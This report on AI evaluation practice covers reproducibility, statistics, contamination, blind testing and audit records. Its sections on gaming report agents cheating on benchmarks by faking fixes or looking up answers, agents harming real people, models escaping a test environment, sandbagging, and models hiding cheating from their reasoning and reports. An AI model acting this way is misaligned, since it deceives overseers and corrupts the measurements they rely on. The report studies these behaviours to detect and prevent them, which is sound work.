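It is hard to keep a hosted model fixed because its provider can change it without notice. Some providers offer "pinned" versions with a date in the name. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, but Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, note that nobody has clearly shown how far this promise holds in practice. Even if the weights, the model's learned parameters, stay the same, the provider may change its processors,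 serving software or the filters around the model.

Evaluators can partly guard against unnoticed changes by running the same small set of questions at the start and end of each test. A large shift in the answers would show that something had changed, but would not identify the cause. If the provider retires the model, evaluators can no longer repeat the test.

A government that holds the weights on its own network has much more control. It can calculate a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and use it to confirm years later that it is testing the same model. It can also keep the processors, software and batch size the same. Special software can remove the effect of batching, though it tends to run more slowly. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports systems whose outputs were identical down to the last bit across repeated runs, whatever else the server was processing.

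The Network considers faulty serving a particular risk when evaluators host a local copy of a model themselves, for example if they use the wrong conversation format for the model. A second laboratory with different processors may also get slightly different outputs from the same model file. An agency can keep a local copy of a closed model only if the developer supplies one.

Identical outputs are useful for investigating a disputed answer, because anyone with the same set-up can reproduce the run, but they do not make a score more accurate. If an agent succeeds by luck in a run that the software repeats exactly, it will succeed in every repeat, and the evaluator still has only one observation. To learn how much the results vary, the evaluator has to change the random seed between runs and allow some randomness in the choice of tokens.

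### Keeping the final items separate

The Network recommends an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items, in addition to the tuning set, which has 70 to 80% of the items, and the unseen final set. Evaluators use the exploratory set to try things out and read the model's answers closely before they start comparing prompts. The three sets should not overlap.

Tuning on the final set inflates the score, just as picking the best of many variants on a leaderboard does, because the winning score is partly luck. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on the same 200 items, and any two prompts get different results on about 20 of those items by chance. On average, the best prompt will score about 83%, and the extra three points will disappear on new items. A comparison between vendors is also unfair if the evaluator tried 20 prompts for one vendor's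 product and only one for its rival's.

Splitting test items into separate sets for tuning and final testing makes the final score less precise. If an agency has 200 items and keeps a quarter for the final test, a score of 80% on those 50 items has a margin of error of about 11 points. The Network treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tuning items matters more. An agency with this few items could tune on public or retired questions and keep all 200 for the final test, provided the tuning questions resemble the test items.

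A final set also loses its value if evaluators see a disappointing score, change the prompt and run the same items again. Preregistration makes this harder to hide. Evaluators write down the experiments they plan to run, and even a draft of the report, and have someone approve them before they start work on the model.

### How many items a comparison needs

A score of 80% on 200 items has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 5.5 points either way. Suppose a rival product scores 84% on a different set of 200 items from the same source. Both scores are uncertain, so the standard error of the difference is larger, about 3.8 points, and the 95% interval for the rival's lead is roughly −3.5 to 11.5 points. Two equally good products would differ by 4 points or more about 30% of the time, so the lead is weak evidence that the rival is better.

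Evaluators can calculate in advance how many items they need. They commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that really exists. For true accuracies of 80% and 84%, the number of items per model is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.04²,

or about 1,440. The 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a gap of 2 points instead of 4 would take roughly four times as many.

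Evaluators need fewer items if they give both models the same ones. They can then count only the items on which one model succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the better model alone succeeds on 8% of items and the other alone succeeds on 4%. The gap is still 4 points, but about 590 items are enough. The reduction depends on the models tending to fail on the same items, whereas similar mistakes make a panel of LLM judges less useful. If the two models' successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 30% of items, and using the same items would barely reduce the number needed.

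Even 590 items is a lot for a small agency. An analyst who wrote and checked two a day would need well over a working year. With 200 shared items, the better model in this example would win 16 disagreements and lose 8. If the models were equally good, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 15% of the time. The test therefore could not establish which product was better, and the agency could choose on price.

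Tests for dangerous capabilities face a different problem, because the success rate that matters may be close to zero. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a cyberattack, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, using a one-sided 95% limit. To lower that limit to 1%, evaluators would need about 300 failures in a row.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Repeating each item also narrows the interval, but the benefit depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that the test might have contained. An agency usually wants to know generalised accuracy, since next year's shipping reports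 will not be the ones in the test.

Suppose a model scores 80% on 200 items, with half of the variance in its results coming from some items being harder than others and half from the model's inconsistency on the same item. The 95% margins of error would be as follows.

| | One run of each item | Five runs of each item |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark accuracy** | ±3.9 points | ±1.8 points |
| **Generalised accuracy** | ±5.5 points | ±4.3 points |

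Extra runs reduce the first margin towards zero, but they can never bring the second below 3.9 points, because they don't remove the chance involved in choosing the 200 items. An evaluator who ran each item 100 times and reported a tiny margin of error would be right about the benchmark but could still mislead a buyer.

The usual method calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. NIST's *New Report* explains that the resulting interval is valid for generalised accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalised accuracy.

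Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a method that common evaluation practice lacks, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the model assumes that if p is the chance of a correct answer, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty.

A system with an ability of 2.0 would have about an 80% chance on an item with a difficulty of 0.6, and a 50% chance on one with a difficulty of 2.0. The method treats the items' difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates them together with the systems' abilities. When many systems answer the same items, each system's results help show which items are hard, which reduces the uncertainty in all the estimates.

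The researchers tried the method on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They tested the models on GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but the intervals were narrower. The method requires extra assumptions, such as the bell curve, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

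Evaluators can also use the method to find patterns that are lost in an average. A group of models scored about 83% on both of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one on tables of penguin data and one on logical fallacies. The models were more consistent on each penguin question, and the penguin questions differed more in difficulty, so an engineer could learn more by studying the ones that models kept failing. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little relation to how difficult the questions were for the models, so an agency should be wary when an expert says a test is difficult enough.

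No formula can correct for a poor choice of items, such as 200 questions written by one analyst about a single port. Evaluators can learn more about generalised accuracy by having several analysts write items about different regions.

### Average success and reliability

If each run is independent, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time completes five runs in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and twenty in a row 12% of the time.

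An agent's average success rate does not show whether its failures are predictable. Suppose two agents each succeed 80% of the time on 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 80 tasks and fails the other 20. The second has an 80% chance on every task. If each agent attempts every task five times, the first succeeds on all five attempts for 80 tasks, and the second does so for about 33. An agency could avoid giving the first agent the 20 tasks it cannot do, but the second could fail on any task. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) uses this distinction to argue that single-run accuracy is not enough. It adds that 90% accuracy may be acceptable for an assistant whose work a person checks, but inadequate for an agent that acts alone.

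In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured reliability by running 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was a version of the customer service benchmark τ-bench, with 26 tasks left after earlier researchers removed 24 faulty ones.

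The twelve measures covered consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the harm its failures caused. To measure consistency of outcome, the researchers calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaged the results. A task that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds in four of five runs scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three of five runs scores 0.04.

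Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was fairly low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run but in a different order, which makes it harder for an auditor to compare two runs.

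Most models performed well despite broken tools and altered data formats, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. An agency could easily test for this by asking five analysts to write the same request in their own words and checking whether the software's answers change.

An agent that fails every run scores a perfect 1 for consistency, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate. The study covered two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so other agents built on the same models might behave differently. Still, it found that accuracy and reliability can diverge, which is a good reason for evaluators to report both.

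Reliability can be measured without dozens of runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) describes a statistical method that estimates results over repeated runs by pooling information across a whole benchmark. Its estimates from five runs per task closely followed those from 80 runs per task. Five runs still reveal little about any single task, because an agent that passes all five could have a true success rate as low as 55%.

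### Attempts to reproduce published results

Researchers who try to reproduce published AI results often fail before they have any results to compare statistically. Angermeir and colleagues examined 85 studies that used language models, all from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of the 69 appeared to provide complete code and data. The team tried to run those 18, but only five were complete enough to work. None of the five reproduced fully; two seemed to reproduce partly and three not at all.

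The team ran each working study repeatedly and counted a result as likely reproducible if the original figure fell within a 95% interval from the new runs. Only five studies reached this stage, so its failure rate is very uncertain. The earlier failures are more informative. Thirteen of the 18 studies failed because something was missing or would not run, and the original researchers could have found these problems by asking a colleague to try their files on another computer.

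Batzner and colleagues reran three older models on 14 benchmarks from HELM, a public evaluation project at Stanford, and compared the results with the official records answer by answer. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the individual scores matched, and random sampling could explain the rest. On another benchmark, the official records for the model Pythia contained empty answers, all of which had scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored slightly higher. They could not compare results on a third benchmark because a change in the data software had reordered the rows, so the same instructions selected different examples.

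The researchers found these causes because they had the individual answers from both runs. An average score would have hidden most of them. When the official records lacked details of how the model was served, the researchers could detect a mismatch but not always explain it.

*RECLAIM* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. When no code was available, the best agent, Muse Spark 1.2, succeeded on 15% of papers. In a category that required retraining models, four agents fully recovered the published number for 15% to 27% of papers. These rates depend on the agents' skill as well as the papers' quality, so a failed reproduction does not mean that the result is false. The rates do suggest that a written description is a poor substitute for working code. By comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 reached its corrected score of 95% on CORE-Bench, which supplies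 the code.

### How much re-running is enough

Repeating every test is too expensive. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the evaluations in their collection once would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, even excluding the expensive ones that use agents or human graders. A common solution is to repeat a random sample.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent evaluator re-run 2% of all submitted evaluations. The sample would include every submitting organisation at least once per cycle and otherwise favour results close to a safety limit. For each agent test, the submitter would have to preserve the version of the test environment, the task, the agent's configuration, the sampling settings and the random seed. A governance body would settle disputes using the recorded evidence. The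 researchers have not yet tried the scheme in practice.

Re-running a random 2% of evaluations may deter carelessness, because no organisation could be sure of escaping a check, but it would find few of the errors. If 10 of 100 evaluations were wrong, re-running two at random would have about a 19% chance of including at least one of the faulty ones. For a decision as serious as approving a military system, the agency should arrange a second run of the relevant evaluation instead of relying on random sampling.

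Raza and colleagues propose investigating any re-run that falls outside the original result's confidence interval. This rule is simple, but the interval is often the wrong width. In the earlier example with five runs of 200 items, the interval for generalised accuracy was 4.3 points either way. If a second laboratory runs the same items five times, the choice of items adds no uncertainty to the comparison, and the two scores should agree within about 2.5 points. A discrepancy of 4 points would deserve investigation, but the proposed rule would not require it.

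If the second laboratory writes 200 new items of the same kind, the choice of items adds uncertainty to both scores, and they should agree within about 6.1 points. The original band would then be too narrow and would flag about one valid result in six. The two laboratories should therefore set the band together before the second run, based on whether they will use the same items and how many times they will run them.

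Repeating only part of a test saves money but catches only large errors. If each laboratory ran the same 50 items once, their scores could differ by up to about 11 points through inconsistency alone.

A second laboratory can reuse the first one's software or write its own from the published method. Reusing the software is quick and shows whether the records are complete, but a bug in the scoring code would produce the same wrong score twice. Writing new software can expose such a bug, along with any instruction the first team forgot to write down. The Association for Computing Machinery calls this approach "replicability" when the new team develops all its materials independently. This approach costs much more, so an agency could reserve it for tests that many offices will use.

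The amount of testing should also depend on how close the score is to the one that would change the decision. If the pass mark is 80% and the software scores 88%, about 65 items are enough to put the whole 95% confidence interval above the mark. A score of 82% would need about 1,420 items. An agency that cannot write that many good items should treat 82% as borderline, even if many laboratories reproduce it.

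## How can a test resist gaming?

A score can be too high even when several laboratories reproduce it. The vendor may have tuned its product to the test, test items may have leaked into the training data, or the model may have used a shortcut that avoids the task. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in real use.

### Tuning to the test

A developer that knows which benchmarks buyers look at can train its model for them and publish only the flattering scores. For example, on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, its open-weight Chinese model V4 Pro was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, American models then about two months old. But when CAISI ran nine benchmarks in April 2026, the model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, and two of them used unpublished items.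 The table shows six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Items | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPQA-Diamond** (science) | Public | 91% | 90% |
| **OTIS-AIME-2025** (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** (bug fixing) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| **CTF-Archive-Diamond** (hacking) | Built by CAISI from challenges on an outside platform | 46% | 32%, estimated from a sample |
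| **ARC-AGI-2 semi-private** (abstract reasoning) | Unpublished | 63% | 46% |
| **PortBench** (rewriting programs in another language) | Unpublished | 60% | 44% |

CAISI also combined all the results into one scale, where Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek V4's odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 would therefore solve it about 75% of the time.

Tuning could explain why DeepSeek V4 did well on the public science and mathematics tests but trailed by 16 or 17 points on the unpublished items. The model could also be weaker at abstract puzzles and long programming tasks. To isolate the effect of tuning, an evaluator would need two equally difficult sets of items on the same skill, one public and one private.

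Tuning can be honest. If an agency publishes sample shipping puzzles and a vendor trains its software on similar ones, the software may really get better at sorting shipping reports. The agency has a problem only if real reports differ from the puzzles.

### Leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from open-source projects, which many developers also use to train models. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every model the company examined could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solutions and might have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

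Leaked answers do more damage when the test is faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, such as using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. A model that remembers the original fix can supply the unstated name and pass, while a better programmer fails if it has never seen that fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

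At least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty, so a model that had not memorized the faulty ones could hardly have scored much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to any model's score, but it stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

The replacement did not last long. The Decoder reported that the best scores on the replacement's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that OpenAI then found that roughly 30% of the benchmark was broken. In one task, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test expected two. OpenAI did not name another replacement.

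### Shortcuts during the test

An AI agent can also get credit for work it has not done. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes CAISI's search of its own past evaluations for such cases. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it, whether or not the model understood that it was breaking a rule. An AI tool searched the logs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. The paper's percentages are minimums because the tool may have missed some cases.

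| Benchmark | Shortcut | Share of runs that passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybench** (hacking puzzles) | Finding published answers online | 0.3% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Looking up a later version of the code | 0.1% |
| **SWE-bench Verified** | Satisfying the tests without fixing the bug | 0.2% |
| **CVE-Bench** (attacks on known software flaws) | Causing the required effect without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

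Rates this low barely change an average, but they can distort comparisons because some models cheat more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found that o4-mini passed five of 498 tasks without a real fix, which raised its score by up to one percentage point. The other four models passed none this way. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same tasks, and the cheating CAISI detected could have raised the average pass rate by up to 4.8 points.

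Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench answer without solving the puzzle, and none succeeded. CAISI's *Background* cites a larger effect at Scale AI, where models' performance fell by about 15% after evaluators blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks.

CAISI's figures come mostly from models released in 2025 or earlier, but newer ones also cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested in its cyber evaluations attempted to cheat in some runs. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates count attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's, which count successful cheating. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes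 capability results, and it believes that cheating has not inflated any published results.

Cheating had a much larger effect on a test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR estimated that the model could manage tasks of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, over 270 hours if it counted as success, and 71 hours if the cheating runs were discarded. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, so the 95% interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

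### Defences and their costs

| Defence | What it guards against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind test set** | Tuning to the items or training on them | Outsiders cannot find faulty items |
| **Public questions with private answers** | Memorising the answer key | Anyone who can solve the questions can rebuild the key |
| **Rotating or generated items** | Gradual leakage | Constant work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
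| **Limits on repeat submissions** | Learning about hidden items from a series of scores | Honest vendors wait longer to find out whether a change helped |
| **Closed test environment** | Looking up answers, and harm outside the test | Less realistic conditions |
| **Contamination checks** | Unnoticed leaks | A clean result does not prove that the model has never seen the items |

Blind items may not stay secret after the first test, because when an evaluator sends them to a model on a company's servers, the company can record them. ARC-AGI-2's test set is called "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen it. To keep its items secret, an agency can run the model on its own machines or get the developer's agreement not to keep the prompts. Otherwise it should not reuse them as blind items.

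Rotating test items takes a lot of work. Suppose an agency has 200 items and replaces a quarter of them every three months. An analyst who writes and checks two a day would need 25 working days each quarter. After a year the test would share no items with the original, and a rise in scores from 80% to 84% might mean only that the new items were easier. The agency could check this by running the same frozen open-weight model on every version.

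Software can generate new items more cheaply, for instance by changing the ship names, dates and report numbers in an existing puzzle. But a model can learn the pattern that the old and new items share, and a changed date might make a second ship fit the evidence.

CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline to stop agents from looking up answers. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that agents in its cyber tests may still install software and visit approved websites, because some legitimate tasks require this. Blocking all internet access could make the tests understate what a model can do.

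AISI had allowed open internet access for that reason in the cyber evaluation where agents acted against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding checks that tasks can be solved. Also in July 2026, two OpenAI models left a test environment and hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026).

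Unclear rules can make a comparison unfair even in a closed environment. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench forbade agents to look up any additional information, although CAISI thought they could reasonably read the target program's source code. An agent that obeyed the rule was at a disadvantage. The new instructions allow agents to read the source code and count it as a failure if they cause the effect without exploiting the intended flaw. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules in the scoring, because otherwise a model can gain by ignoring them. Graders can also run extra checks that the agent does not know about.

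To look for contamination, an evaluator can compare a model's scores on old items and freshly written ones. Suppose it gets 90% on 200 old items and 80% on 200 new ones. The 10-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new items might just be harder, so the evaluator should also test a model whose training ended before the old items were published. If that model's score drops by a similar amount on the new items, difficulty is the likelier cause.

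### NIST's blind testing programme

In July 2026 NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Data providers submit an unpublished dataset and a meaningful task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in an isolated environment with common data, metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026). NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a government category for sensitive material that is not secret.

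An agency with good data but no testing staff could learn how leading models perform on its own task without releasing the data. Developers see how their models compare with others but cannot train on the test items because they do not receive them. A company that supplied both a dataset and a model would already know the questions, so NIST would have to exclude that model from the dataset's rankings.

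NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests in which the model receives text and an image and must write an answer. One has 641 trials on controlling quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can trap single electrons. Another has 10,000 trials on sorting out variations in the human genome. The third has 3,000 trials on recognising public safety events, and its scoring can penalise a missed event more heavily than a false alarm. Results appear on a public leaderboard with measures of uncertainty and the names of the submitting organisations.

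The evaluation period began in August, and at launch NIST had results from only one model. NIST plans to expand the programme in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. It warns in its *FAQs* not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, but says some generalisation may become possible once the programme has many of both. A model that interprets genome images well may be poor at sorting shipping reports. None of the three tests involves a long series of actions or an enemy trying to deceive the model, so an agency choosing defence software can learn little from the early scores.

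### Supervised, sealed examinations

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing AI models the way schools and professional bodies run supervised exams. Models would answer secret questions in identical sealed environments, and the system would log and digitally sign every input and output. Examiners would replace a fixed share of the questions each round and publish the ones they remove. Any developer could enter a model by paying for the computing power it used.

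The group built a prototype called PeerBench, in which outside contributors write the tests. Before a contributor tests any model, the system records a hash, which works like a checksum, of the questions and scoring program, so the contributor cannot quietly swap in questions that favour one model. At least three reviewers look at a small random portion of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. The test then gets a weight of

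0.7 × quality + 0.3 × (reputation / 100),

where the reputation term is capped at 0.6 and a negative total counts as zero. A test rated 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 100 gets a weight of 1.35. A test rated −0.5 from the same contributor gets no weight, so it has no effect on a model's score. When a test retires, PeerBench publishes the questions, reviews and model responses.

The prototype is less secure than the examination the group describes. Contributors send their questions to models that developers host, so a developer can see the questions and train its next model on them. The group acknowledges this risk and expects a new model's score to become fair once all the tests that predate the model have been retired.

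Reviewers also build their reputation by agreeing with the consensus, and they can see one another's ratings. A reviewer who noticed a fault that everyone else had missed would lose standing for reporting it. Collecting each reviewer's ratings before they see the others would reduce this problem.

Deciding when to test models also involves a compromise. The fairest way to compare them is to test them all at once, on questions written before any of them came out, and never reuse those questions. But developers would then have to wait for the next session, and scores from different sessions would be hard to compare. Testing each model on request is faster, but later models may face different or leaked questions. PeerBench aims to offer both and for now favours testing on request.

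Some researchers use public questions to find out why a model fails, and they may object that hidden tests would slow progress. Wohnig and colleagues would keep retired questions and older benchmarks open for practice and use secret questions only for certified scores. They accept that feedback would be slower. The delay is reasonable for an agency making a major purchase, but probably too long for a developer checking daily changes to a model.

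Cost is a more serious objection. The group suggests that an existing neutral body such as NIST could host the service, with modest fees and public funding. But the service would also need a steady supply of good questions. PeerBench relies on volunteers to write them, with rewards and penalties, and an agency whose questions require a security clearance would have far fewer people to draw on.

### Secret items and public scrutiny

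Three engineers reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI created the set in 2024, but OpenAI still found at least 82 faulty tasks in 2026. Because the tasks were public, outsiders could help look for faults, but developers could also train on the tasks. A private test of similar quality would probably contain many faults that outsiders could not discover.

Secrecy can also hide an unfair selection of questions. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. Suppose two models can each solve half of a large pool of questions, and one model's successes don't predict the other's. If the organisers keep only the questions the first model failed, that model will score close to zero and the second will score about 50%. Someone who saw only the final questions might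 not notice anything wrong, so evaluators should also disclose how they chose the questions.

An agency can publish test items after retiring them, so that outsiders can look for mistakes. But the agency may already have bought the software by then. It should keep every product's answers so that it can remove any faulty items, recalculate the scores and see whether its decision would have changed.

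Publishing a random sample of test items lets reviewers check the test earlier. If an agency releases 50 of 600 items and reviewers find no faults in them, up to about 33 of the 600 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. The agency has to replace the 50 items it released, and someone else should draw the sample so that the agency cannot pick only its best items.

Another public body could also inspect the whole set of test items in confidence, which would find more faults without using up any items. But every extra reader makes a leak more likely, and two groups of specialists with similar training may miss the same mistakes. For a test that many offices will use, a second body's inspection is probably worth the risk. A smaller project could manage with a published sample.

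### Models that recognise tests

Keeping test questions secret does not help much if a model can tell a test from real work, because questions that are new to the model can still look like test questions. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and was often aware of its situation. AISI could not establish when the agents in its July incident believed they were in a test, or whether they understood that they were affecting real people.

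A model might perform worse on purpose in a danger test, which researchers call sandbagging. Its score would look the same as that of a model that lacked the ability. In a fitness test, a model might follow the rules more carefully than it would in daily use.

Asking a model what it did is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Many cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. Others considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. The experiments concerned cheating, but a sandbagging model might be no more forthcoming.

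Evaluators with access to a model's weights can briefly train it on correct answers. A very large improvement after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability, though a small improvement would not rule out sandbagging.

Evaluators can also make a test look more like real work, but this conflicts with containment. An agent may recognize a test if the network has no internet connection and no other users, but full internet access would allow it to harm outsiders.

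An agency testing software for its own use could also occasionally slip reports with known answers into the normal workflow and compare the results with those of the formal test. Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities can't do the same, because they have no ordinary stream of cyberattacks in which to hide a test item.

Better behaviour in future tests could be misleading too. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, because that suggested OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR will worry that they have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators cannot determine whether this has happened through a conventional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

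## What must be recorded for an audit?

An auditor needs logs that show how the system produced each answer, and documents that show what the evaluators planned, changed and left out. An auditor who receives only a score of 82% cannot tell whether the system solved its tasks, found the answers online or benefited from a lenient grader.

### What a complete record holds

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to keep full logs of both the model under test and any LLM judge, since an average score is not enough. They should also record the model version, provider, code version and settings, because the logs may be impossible to interpret later without them. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader saw, its rubric and its decision. The table adds what an auditor would need to check whether evaluators changed their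 rules or hid a bad run.

| Part of the record | What it should contain | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| **Purpose and plan** | The decision at stake, planned runs, main score, pass mark and date of approval | Whether evaluators changed the rules after seeing results |
| **Test items** | Version of the item set, and which items were for tuning | Whether two scores come from the same test |
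| **System** | Model version, provider, scaffold and active safeguards | Whether the agency is buying what the evaluators tested |
| **Settings** | Temperature, reasoning effort, token and step limits, number of attempts | Whether another team could repeat the run |
| **Code** | Commit hash of the harness and grading program | Whether a known bug affected the score |
| **Transcript** | Every input, output, tool call and error message, with times | How the system reached its answer |
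| **Grading** | The grader's input, rubric and verdict, and any human correction | Whether the verdict was right |
| **Failed and discarded runs** | The same material as for the runs that count, plus the reason for discarding them | Whether evaluators kept only flattering runs |
| **Changes** | Who changed what, when and why, and the effect on the score | Whether a correction was justified |

Evaluators should save the full text that reached the model, not just the template they wrote. An agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's provider at once, and Kirgis and colleagues note that they can be difficult to reconstruct afterwards. A product's name and version number can also be misleading. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a package of safeguards that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded, so they want a record of the configuration actually in use.

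The Network also advises evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run. If the labels are dated, an auditor can see whether someone relabelled a final run as debugging after a disappointing result.

A preregistered plan should specify the main score, the pass mark, the number of runs, when evaluators may discard a run, and how to score cheating. The treatment of cheating greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators should set such rules before seeing the results, because choosing them afterwards means choosing the conclusion as well.

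In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) planned a human check of a measure they called the Construct Sensitivity Ratio, but later dropped the check. They then followed a fallback in their original plan, renaming the measure the Contrast Selectivity Ratio and withdrawing the claims that had depended on the check. Readers can judge that decision because the plan was made before it.

### An invented record

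Here is a shortened record from an imaginary test of the shipping software.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| **Plan** | Approved March 2: one full run of 200 items, pass mark 80% |
| **System** | Product version 4.1, on the vendor's servers; limit of 30 steps |
| **Code** | Commit 7f3a91c |
| **March 10, 16:10** | Full run stopped after 140 items, 105 passed; reason given: "server fault" |
| **March 10, 18:40** | Test engineer changes the rubric to accept "MV" before a ship's name |
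| **March 11** | Full run of 200 items, 164 passed (82%) |
| **Item 57, March 11** | Output: "MV Halcyon; reports 7, 19 and 22"; judge awards 4 points of 5; pass |

Because the full record also holds every answer, an auditor could regrade the March 11 answers under the old rubric. Suppose six of them fail. The score drops to 158 out of 200, or 79%, so the rubric change decided the result. The change is reasonable, since "MV" only means "motor vessel". But the engineer made it after seeing answers to the final items, and may have looked only for grading mistakes that lowered the software's score. The auditor should therefore also look for wrong answers that the rubric passed.

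The auditor could not verify that the server failed, because the only evidence is the engineer's note. The auditor also could not rule out an earlier run that nobody logged, confirm that the vendor's servers ran version 4.1, or tell from the record whether the 200 puzzles resemble real shipping reports.

### Why pass or fail is not enough

Kirgis and colleagues argue that buyers draw three conclusions from a benchmark score: that the agent has the ability, that the ability will carry over to real work, and that the agent will use it safely. A list of passes and failures cannot confirm any of them. An agent may pass by taking a shortcut or fail because a tool is missing. In one case they cite, researchers at Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% by installing missing software packages. Pass-or-fail results also don't show how badly an agent fails. A coding agent that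 makes a small typing error gets the same zero as one that deletes a branch of the project.

The group demonstrated log analysis on τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark where an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The researchers gave two LLM judges the full prompt, log and answer key for tasks that agents had failed. The judges checked whether the agent had followed the policy and the customer's instructions, and if so, whether the benchmark was at fault. The researchers then examined every task themselves.

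Of the 25 faulty tasks found among the 50, nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Including these tasks made the models' average score 48% lower than it was without them.

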